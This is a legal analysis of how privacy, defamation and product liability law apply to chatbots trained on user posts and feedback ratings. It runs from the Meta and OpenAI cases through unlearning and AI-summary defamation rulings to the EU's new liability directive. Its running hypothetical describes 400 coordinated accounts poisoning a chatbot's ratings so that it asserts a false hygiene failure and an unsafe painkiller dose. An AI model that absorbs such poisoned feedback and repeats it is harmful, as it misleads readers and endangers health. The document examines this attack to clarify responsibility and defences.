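The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts to build an assistant adapted to regional habits, and saw no reliable alternative that would intrude less. They found that users could expect this sort of training only for posts made since 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. For older posts, they relied on Meta's safeguards. Users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private, and Meta removed some identifying details.

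The court's reasoning is weakest for people who appear in someone else's posts. It acknowledged that they can't change the settings on an account that isn't theirs, but allowed the training because it considered the intrusion fairly slight. It also held that the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data, such as health information, would apply to these people only once they asked Meta to remove the data. The judges recognised that this reading might need a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice, which they could not seek in urgent proceedings.

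The law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that the judgment is final. However, the judgment covers only the urgent request, which the court decided after a summary examination. A full trial could still reach a different result. The DPC had not prohibited the training either, but had told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in an order dated 2 November 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Garante found the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. The Garante also objected that OpenAI lacked age checks and had not notified it of a data breach. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media.

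A court in Rome suspended the order in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court's full reasoning, published later, rested almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the annulment, described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, which the full reasoning does not support.

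The issue was which country's regulator had the power to act. The DPC had recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the Garante issued the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches committed before that date. The court disagreed and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. The allegations about training remain undecided, and the firm expects the Irish regulator to take them up.

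The Garante's temporary order in the spring of 2023 achieved more than its later fine, which produced neither money nor a ruling on the law. In response to the order, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, and restored it after giving Europeans, among other things, a way to object to training on their data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI training, subject to a balancing test and an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also allow some leftover sensitive data in training sets, with safeguards. These changes would largely write into law what the board and the Cologne court had already accepted. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. ADVANT Nctm still treated its outcome as open in June 2026, and the DPC's December statement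 applied the existing GDPR.

### Changed terms and deleted models in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms to train AI on data collected under a stricter promise. For example, a company that promised in 2022 not to share or reuse customers' messages could not undo that promise in 2024 by changing its online terms.

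The warning came in a non-binding blog post, and the FTC has since taken down many of its AI posts from that period. The legal argument does not depend on the post, since the FTC used the same principle as early as 2004. It took action that year against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme, for applying a looser privacy policy to data the company already held. Section 5 has not changed, although the agency's current leadership may be less willing to use it against AI developers.

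It would be hard to make such a case against Anthropic's openly announced change of default in 2025, because the change excluded old chats unless users resumed them. The warning better fits a developer that starts training on an archive of old conversations and mentions this only in a revised policy.

The FTC has also required companies to delete models built on data they should not have used. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, over allegations that the company had misled people about facial recognition and kept the photos of users who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built from data its app had collected from children without parental permission.

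In a 2023 case over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that the company had kept children's voice recordings and disregarded parents' deletion requests. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed not to improve its products with data that people had asked it to delete. This case is closer to chatbot training because the recordings came from people using the assistant.

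South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission used the same remedy in January 2025, when it ordered Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers would have enough money to pay. Alipay had built the model on personal information provided without users' consent, according to the commission's *The PIPC Sanctions Kakao Pay and Apple for Unlawful Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025).

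Deletion is a strong deterrent because the company loses what it gained from the data. But these models were specialised, and deleting a general-purpose model would also take it away from every clinic and programmer who relies on it. A regulator would find that harder to justify when only a small share of the training data was at issue.

### Why a withdrawn conversation stays in the weights

Scatter Lab could permanently stop Luda from using a stored sentence by deleting it. But deleting a conversation does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the weights slightly for each batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones.

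A model with a single weight, w, shows the difficulty. Suppose w starts at 0 and each training example x moves it halfway towards x:

new w = w + 0.5(x − w).

Anna's example is 10 and Ben's is 4. Training on Anna's moves the weight w from 0 to 5, and training on Ben's then moves it to 4.5. If Anna then withdraws consent, the developer can't subtract the 5 that her example added, because that would leave −0.5, while a model trained only on Ben's example would have a weight of 2. Ben's example pulled the weight down only because Anna's had already pushed it above 4. A large model has billions of weights and is trained on far more examples, whose effects depend on one another in the same way.

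The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without Anna's data, either from the beginning or from a copy saved before the developer used her data. Nobody will do this for a large model each time one person changes a setting. Developers can reduce the computation needed by dividing the data among several smaller models and retraining only the one affected, but this can make the whole system less accurate. They can also try to adjust the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data, but it is difficult to prove that this has removed the data's influence rather than just made it harder to detect.

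Meta offered the Cologne court only a promise not to use the data in future training, so that the information would fade. The judges accepted this, though they acknowledged that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent and thought this put a central privacy right seriously in question. The information does fade in the example with one weight, where each further training example of 4 halves the gap between the model that saw Anna's data and the one that didn't, from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.625. It may fade much more slowly in a real model if the later examples concern other subjects, as the headline experiment by Hillel and colleagues suggests.

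Anna can still stop future training, have the stored conversation deleted and complain to a regulator. If the model repeats Anna's personal details, the developer can add a filter to block them. None of these steps reverses a general change in the model's tone or opinions that the conversation helped cause.

### People who only receive the answers

In the bakery case, whoever runs the 400 accounts might comply with every privacy law described here, because they want the developer to train on their ratings and would consent to it. Under the GDPR, they could later ask the developer to delete those ratings. Deletion would remove evidence of the campaign, unless the developer was entitled to keep it, for example to defend a legal claim.

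The baker has fewer rights, because the GDPR protects identifiable living people, not companies. If the business is named after the baker, a false report of a failed inspection might count as inaccurate personal data, and the baker could demand that the developer correct or erase it. If the shop belongs to a company called Corner Bakery, the company probably has no such right.

The reader who took a double dose of painkillers is in an even weaker position, because the false statement about the dose is not about a person. The Cologne judges expressly excluded this kind of harm from their assessment of the training because they considered disinformation and manipulation by the finished AI too hard to foresee. They left people to pursue such harm separately.

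Consumer law could go further. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches, the resulting order banned the company from using the technology for five years and required it to delete images and algorithms. On similar reasoning, the FTC might treat careless training on user ratings as unfair if it caused substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid. That would be a new use of its powers, and even if the FTC ordered a company to test future updates, the reader would still have to sue to recover the cost of the hospital bill.

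## Court decisions on platforms whose output is shaped by users

Regulators' orders rarely compensate the person harmed by a false answer, so the baker would probably have to sue. A court would decide whether the 400 accounts or the developer made the statement. No court appears to have ruled on a model that users shifted through feedback. But judges have for years decided cases about search suggestions, star ratings and comment pages that companies assemble from many users' activity, and they have recently begun to rule on chatbots and AI summaries.

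### Search suggestions

The closest precedent concerns Google's autocomplete, which bases its suggestions partly on other people's searches. In May 2010 a German businessman, R.S., found that typing his name into Google produced the suggestions "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He and his company sued Google, saying he had no connection with Scientology or fraud and that none of the search results suggested one.

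An appeal court in Cologne rejected the claim. It took a suggestion to mean only that earlier users had typed those words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages, and it considered this true. The claimants also raised attempts at manipulation, but this did not change the court's interpretation.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned that decision in *Google "Autocomplete"* in May 2013. The court reasoned that people expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, because Google designs the feature to be useful. The suggestions therefore asserted a real connection between R.S. and fraud. The court attributed this assertion directly to Google, whose program had analysed users' behaviour and combined the words. Google could not use the immunity that German law gives to services that carry other people's content.

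But the BGH held that Google could be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions, because developing the software was lawful and a defamatory combination could arise only if users searched in a certain way. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance and was responsible, in principle, only once it knew of a violation. After a complaint, it had to prevent such violations in future, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary.

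The BGH thus treated Google as the author but gave it some of the leniency that courts usually reserve for hosts. husovec.eu's *Liability for Algorithm Design & Big Data* (2013), a legal commentary, reports that the decision confused commentators and finds parts of it contradictory. The compromise still makes sense for a service that users shape, because the company composes the output and can correct it but can't foresee everything users will enter. The people who searched for "R.S. fraud" are in much the same position as the 400 accounts.

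A Hong Kong judge took a similar view of authorship in *Yeung v Google*. Google's autocomplete suggestions had linked Albert Yeung, a businessman, to the triad gangs Sun Yee On and 14K. On 5 August 2014 Deputy Judge Marlene Ng held that Yeung had a good arguable case that Google was the publisher, and let the claim against the American company proceed (Inforrm, 2014). The judge reasoned that Google "recombines and aggregates" data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong tycoon can sue Google over 'autocomplete' search suggestions, court rules*. This was a preliminary decision on jurisdiction, not a finding that Google had defamed anyone, and Google appealed (Primerus).

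Google had faced coordinated manipulation of its ordinary results even earlier. In the 2000s, people agreed to link the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, which pushed that page to the top of searches for the phrase. Google wrote in 2005 that it did not condone such "Googlebombs" but was reluctant to change results by hand. In January 2007 it adjusted its algorithm so that most of them stopped working, explaining that more people had begun to mistake the results for Google's own opinion.

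Google could weaken a coordinated campaign without checking the truth of each claim. The links were public, unlike votes in private chats, so outsiders could also see how the campaign worked.

### Section 230 and "material contribution"

Section 230, part of a 1996 law on online communications, is the main American form of intermediary immunity. Under it, courts may not treat the provider of an "interactive computer service", such as a website or search engine, as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore lose its immunity for a statement it helped create, even if someone else also contributed.

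In the United States, a platform that is immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act remains immune after it receives a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune from liability for anonymous posts even though their victim had told the company they were false. In Germany, under a 2013 Federal Court of Justice ruling on autocomplete suggestions, Google's duty to act begins when it receives such a complaint.

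*Roommates.com*, decided by the federal appeals court for the western states in 2008, supplies the usual test for when a service has helped to develop unlawful content. The company ran a website for people seeking someone to share a home. It made users choose answers about their sex, sexual orientation and children from set lists, then used the answers to match people. The court held that a company develops content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content allegedly unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring the answers, so it had no immunity for them. It did have immunity for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked. (The company eventually won because the court decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.)

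Developers can draw some useful arguments from later cases. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith argued that the review site Yelp had helped create a negative review through its star ratings. The same appeals court disagreed, reasoning that Yelp had only reduced customers' ratings to one overall figure. A developer could similarly describe training on thumbs-up votes as a neutral process that combines what users submit.

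The comparison with star ratings fails because a chatbot's answer doesn't show readers that it is based on votes. A diner who sees 4.2 stars understands that the number summarises other people's opinions. If a chatbot has learned from 400 votes that a bakery failed an inspection, the diner sees the failure presented as fact, with no mention of the 400 accounts that liked that answer.

In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's preview of a collection of Texas court cases showed the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case in the collection, shortly before Colin O'Kroley's name, separated by dots. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because it had only made automated edits to someone else's text, even though those edits created the misleading impression. A developer whose chatbot shortened a web page badly would probably rely on this ruling.

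Some judges have since narrowed Section 230 immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" shown in videos that TikTok had recommended. Users had made the videos, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's choice of what to recommend was the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect the company. The judges drew on a Supreme Court decision from the previous month that had treated platforms' selection of posts as expression the First Amendment can protect.

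If choosing another person's video counts as a company's own speech, writing a new sentence should count too. But courts elsewhere do not have to follow *Anderson*, and another federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a case about Facebook's recommendations.

### Immunity for generated answers

No court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI when Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reviewed the question. The article argues that the immunity covers other people's information, not new statements that an AI company's system generates. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer also conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

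Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, both said in 2023 that they did not intend it to cover tools such as ChatGPT. Their view is helpful but not binding, since judges interpret the text that Congress passed. At a Supreme Court hearing that year in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond selecting or digesting content and so fall outside the law's immunity. The court then decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

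Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to deny Section 230 immunity to generative AI, but it did not pass in that Congress. The bill is weak evidence that the immunity already covers generative AI, because legislators often propose bills to settle doubtful points of law.

In *Bouck*, a trial court let a related claim continue, accepting that a platform's generative AI tools could make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The court ruled before any findings of fact, and the law firm stresses that the ruling does not bind other courts and that the appeals court may never confirm it.

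The argument for immunity in the bakery case is that the false claim came entirely from users who wanted to spread it. Nobody at the developer had heard of the bakery, and the developer applied the same training process to these users' ratings as to everyone else's. If it were liable for every user-supplied falsehood it failed to catch, it might make the chatbot refuse questions about small businesses, which would also hurt honest bakers. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, similarly warns that treating every AI search answer as the company's own could lead to overly restrictive moderation.

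The baker can argue against immunity on the ground that the model composed the sentence and presented it as fact. The developer also chose to train on the ratings. A thumbs-up contains no information about hygiene without the answer it rates, and the chatbot wrote that answer.

The training method could therefore affect who counts as the author. Meta's method trains the chatbot by rewarding answers it generated itself. If the developer instead trained a model to imitate conversations in which users typed the false claim, the users would have supplied much more of the text. The developer's case for immunity would be stronger still if the chatbot quoted a post and linked to it.

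American appeals courts have not settled whether any of these answers would be immune.

### Companies that host other people's comments

Courts have sometimes held companies responsible for comments written entirely by users. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), readers of an Estonian news site responded to an article about a ferry company with abuse and threats against one of the company's owners. The site, Delfi, removed about 20 comments on the day it received a complaint, about six weeks after they were posted. The Estonian courts ordered Delfi to pay the equivalent of €320.

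The European Court of Human Rights held that making Delfi liable for its users' comments did not violate its freedom of expression. Delfi was a commercial publisher that invited comments and controlled them, and many of the comments amounted to hate speech or incitement to violence. The ruling allows a country to impose such liability but doesn't require it. Less than a year later, the same court found that Hungary had violated freedom of expression by holding two websites liable for comments that were offensive but not hateful. A false claim about the baker's hygiene is closer to the Hungarian comments, so *Delfi* is of limited help to the baker.

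In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), Dylan Voller sued three media companies over readers' comments on their Facebook pages. Australia's High Court held by five votes to two that the companies had published the comments because they had encouraged and helped readers to post them, whether or not the companies knew what the comments said. On that reasoning, a developer that asks users for ratings and trains on them might struggle to argue that it is only a passive party. The court did not decide whether the companies had a defence. New South Wales has since created one for hosts that offer an accessible complaints system and take reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint.

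The EU's Court of Justice reached a stricter result under privacy law in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025. An anonymous user of a Romanian classified-ads site had posted a fake advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator shared responsibility for the personal data because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. It had to identify advertisements with sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. The immunity that EU law gives hosts did not excuse the operator from these duties.

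A hygiene record is not sensitive data of this kind, so the baker could not simply rely on the same duty to check in advance. But *Russmedia* weakens the argument that a company is responsible for user material only after somebody complains.

### German rulings on AI summaries

German courts have begun to apply the older cases to generated text. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court explained its reasoning much more fully in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026).

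A Munich publisher and its subsidiary found that Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") to the publisher's name. The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps. It mixed up the publisher with other businesses. One article Google listed as a source did not mention the publisher.

The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings, gave advice and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They distinguished the BGH's autocomplete case because Google had only suggested a question there and had not answered it.

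Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every source.

Google also submitted negative customer reviews to support the overview. This part of the judgment most resembles the bakery case, because users had supplied some of the material. The judges found that reviews by unknown people did not prove the accusations, and that Google had turned the reviews into new statements that the reviewers had not made in those words. If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the disputed claims.

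The court granted an interim injunction. Google told Xpert.Digital that it planned to appeal and described the errors as specific and narrow (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court took a more favourable view of Google (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had complained that Google's AI answers named cheaper imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. The court refused an injunction, holding that Google only provided the technical means of presenting other people's material, and neither steered the content nor made it look like its own commercial communication.

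Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because it preserves the distinction between search engines and publishers. But the Berlin judges were deciding whether Google had used a trademark to promote its own business, not whether it had made a false statement. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's analysis, therefore finds the rulings compatible. It adds that the perfume answers largely matched the ordinary search results, while the Munich overview went beyond them. A chatbot that repeats a claim from its weights without showing a source looks more like the Munich case.

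### Defamation suits against American developers

OpenAI won the first major American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. ChatGPT had generated an answer for a journalist, Fred Riehl, stating that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit Riehl had asked about. Riehl did not believe the answer and did not publish it.

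The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after the parties had exchanged evidence. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The court did not base its decision on Section 230. The ruling gives limited guidance on the bakery case, where customers believed the claim and stopped buying bread.

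Two other cases ended without a ruling on whether the company had defamed the plaintiff. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. The plaintiff in *Battle v. Microsoft*, whom Bing had confused with a convicted terrorist with a similar name, had to take his claim to private arbitration.

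Starbuck's later suit against Google has gone further, as a Delaware judge refused to dismiss it on 24 July 2026. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and much else, and invented sources. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, stressed that the court had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true at this stage and ask only whether he could possibly succeed. Google had assumed for its motion that an AI answer can be defamatory, and the opinion does not discuss Section 230.

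The ruling is most useful on the legal effect of complaints. Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He had posted warnings to Google on X and sent its legal department two letters in July and August 2025, before all 22 statements he is suing over. Adams held that such notices could support a finding of actual malice. Starbuck must still prove that the people at Google responsible for the answers knew of the problem, and the court has not seen what the letters said.

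Adams also let Starbuck rely, for now, on alleged output from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge left the question of whether this output is reliable until both sides have exchanged evidence. Like Grok's output about its own behaviour, it is poor evidence, and Google's records would be much better.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a claim more like the baker's. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that the company is seeking more than $100 million and that a federal court returned the case to the Minnesota courts in January 2026.

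### The baker's claim under American law

Suppose the developer releases the retrained model on 1 June, and the chatbot's answers start to include the claim that the bakery failed its inspection. On 20 June the baker complains and attaches the inspection report, which shows that the bakery passed. The developer does nothing, and the claim keeps appearing in the chatbot's answers.

If Section 230 applied, the baker would lose for both periods, because under *Zeran* the complaint would not remove the immunity. If it didn't apply, the baker would still have to show that someone else received the false statement. A customer who cancelled an order and kept a screenshot would be a good witness. The baker would probably also have to prove that the statement was false, and the inspection report should be enough for that.

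The baker is probably not a public figure, so the baker would generally have to prove only negligence. For the first 19 days, this means showing that the developer trained or tested the model carelessly. The baker could point to the warning that Hillel and colleagues gave major developers. The developer could reply that it filtered ratings, tested the model and warned users about mistakes, and that no reasonable test would have included one bakery. The developer seems more likely to win this part of the case, especially if a court gives warnings to users as much weight as the Georgia court did.

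After 20 June the developer could no longer claim it had no reason to doubt the statement. Ignoring the inspection report would be good evidence of negligence and perhaps of actual malice, which can allow punitive damages. The baker should send the complaint through the developer's official channel and quote the exact answer, since a vague message to a general address would make it easier for the developer to argue that nobody responsible knew.

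The baker could also sue the people behind the 400 accounts, who deliberately caused the chatbot to make the claim. Section 230 would not protect them from liability for information they created themselves. But the developer may be the only one who knows who they are, and American courts usually require some evidence of a valid legal claim before they order a company to identify anonymous users.

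### The baker's claim under German law

Under German law, a court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding it at fault, but damages generally require fault. Companies can also seek such an order to protect their reputation, so Corner Bakery could sue in its own name even though it has no rights under the GDPR.

For the period before 20 June, the result depends on which precedent the court follows. The autocomplete ruling suggests that the developer had no duty to look for false claims in advance. The Munich judges treated generated text more strictly, but they left open whether the duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publisher in that case had complained. A claim for damages for this period would therefore be difficult, and even an order to stop would be uncertain.

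The baker has a strong case after 20 June. The Munich judges required Google to investigate once the publisher had complained, even if the error was not obvious, reasoning that Google could compare its overview with the web pages behind it. A chatbot that learned the claim from ratings may have no page to compare, so its developer would have to check the inspection report or ask the authority that carried out the inspection. This takes more work, but the Munich court placed the burden of supporting such damaging factual claims on Google, and a developer with no source would have little evidence to offer.

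Retraining the model might not end the case. Google told the Munich court that machine learning had since changed the overview and the disputed text no longer appeared. The judges granted the injunction anyway, because the algorithm might produce the text again and Google had not signed an undertaking that set a penalty if it did. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A developer under a similar order could not safely assume that its next version would not repeat the false claim. It would probably need to add a filter for the claim and test each new version before release.

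## Product liability and the division of responsibility

The baker's claims in Germany and the United States protect a reputation, but the reader in version B of the hypothetical case needs compensation for a physical injury. In that version, the chatbot has learned from 400 accounts that twice the labelled dose of a common painkiller is safe, and the reader is in hospital after believing it. Compensation for such injuries falls under product liability and negligence law. A new EU directive makes developers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. American law is less clear, because the chatbot injury cases so far have ended in settlements or are still undecided.

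### Software under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985, lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly covers software and AI systems, even if they run on the company's own servers. It also covers a free chatbot if the developer supplies it in the course of business.

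Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A developer can lose this exemption by taking personal data in exchange for the software, unless it uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gave away an open-source chatbot and trained later versions on users' chats would therefore probably be liable like any other manufacturer.

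A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. According to the directive's recitals (introductory notes), a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The developer could not escape liability by arguing that nobody at the company intended the chatbot to learn the false dose. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not be enough either, because warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

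### Defects that arise after release

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 of the new directive keeps this defence except for defects caused by software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer remains in control as long as it can supply updates. The painkiller chatbot was safe at release but became dangerous when the developer retrained it, so the developer could not use the defence.

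A provider that plans its retraining in advance can avoid a new conformity assessment under the AI Act, but the plan does not protect it from liability if a planned update injures someone.

Another defence covers defects that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed while the manufacturer controlled the product. It would be hard to use here, since researchers have published experiments on poisoned ratings and anyone can test a chatbot by asking it about a painkiller dose.

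The directive applies to products released after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). (The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives 9 December, the date in the original text before a correction.) A chatbot released in November 2026 would at first fall under the old law, which did not mention software. Later retraining could bring it under the new law, because a product that has undergone a "substantial modification" counts as new from the moment of the change. The recitals mention an AI system's continuous learning as one possible cause of such a modification.

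Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A change that leads a chatbot to recommend overdoses probably meets both conditions, but one that only makes it more talkative does not.

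### Getting evidence from the developer

A person injured after relying on an AI system's answer about painkillers has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. A screenshot and a hospital record help, but the developer holds the ratings and test results. Under Article 9 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The claimant could ask for the ratings on painkiller answers, the weight they had in training and the tests the developer ran before the update. The court can require the developer to present this material in an understandable form and can limit who sees trade secrets.

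An injured person could therefore learn much more about an update than the public learns from the training-content summary, but only after the injury.

If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

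A developer that had replaced the faulty version without keeping a copy could not disclose it, and the directive imposes no general duty to keep old versions. The reader would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

The developer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the 400 accounts. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not lower the manufacturer's liability when a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. But the injured person's own fault can lower the compensation, and the developer would certainly point out that the correct dose was on the packet.

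### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Reputational harm, pure economic loss (lost money without any injury or damaged property), privacy infringements and discrimination do not create liability on their own. The directive therefore does not cover the baker's lost sales or what a job applicant loses when a hiring tool wrongly rejects them.

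The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that a company's fault caused damage through AI. That could have helped people with claims outside product liability, but the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

EU countries have to write the new product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Around August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

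National versions of the directive will also differ. Finland will not allow the defence based on undiscoverable defects, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive because countries are not supposed to make its rules stricter or looser.

### Wrong advice as a defect

In both Europe and the United States, developers have a strong argument that bad advice is information rather than a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this principle by excluding information,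 such as the content of an e-book.

An American appeals court had reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

A chatbot differs from a newspaper or a book because its developer supplies the software that composes each answer. The new directive also names AI systems as products and makes their ability to learn relevant to safety. Those provisions would achieve little for chatbots if everything a chatbot wrote were exempt as information. It therefore seems better to read the directive as not exempting everything a chatbot writes, though no court has yet applied it to a chatbot's advice.

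The leading American decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become deeply attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app before he died by suicide. In May 2025 the court allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. It held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The court also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. It had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the app was defective.

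The painkiller reader's lawyers would try to base the claim on design, focusing on the developer's choices to let unverified ratings influence medical answers and to release the update without checking doses. Many states also require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. Leaving ratings out of training on medical questions is an obvious candidate. In California, once the reader shows that the design caused the injury, the developer may have to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks.

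### Negligence and deliberate acts by other people

The reader could also sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. This claim does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia*, the court accepted that the companies owed a duty of care because, on the facts alleged, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

The developer would reply that the 400 accounts caused the injury. American courts sometimes treat a third party's deliberate wrong as a "superseding cause", which breaks the chain between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a third party's act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act was one reason the defendant's conduct was negligent. For example, a burglary does not excuse a landlord who negligently left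 a building's front door broken, because the lock was supposed to prevent burglaries. Filtering ratings serves a similar purpose, and the researchers who tested vote poisoning have warned major developers about the attack.

The order of events also weakens the developer's argument. After the accounts voted, the developer trained on their votes, tested the new version and released it, so it had a chance to find the false dose.

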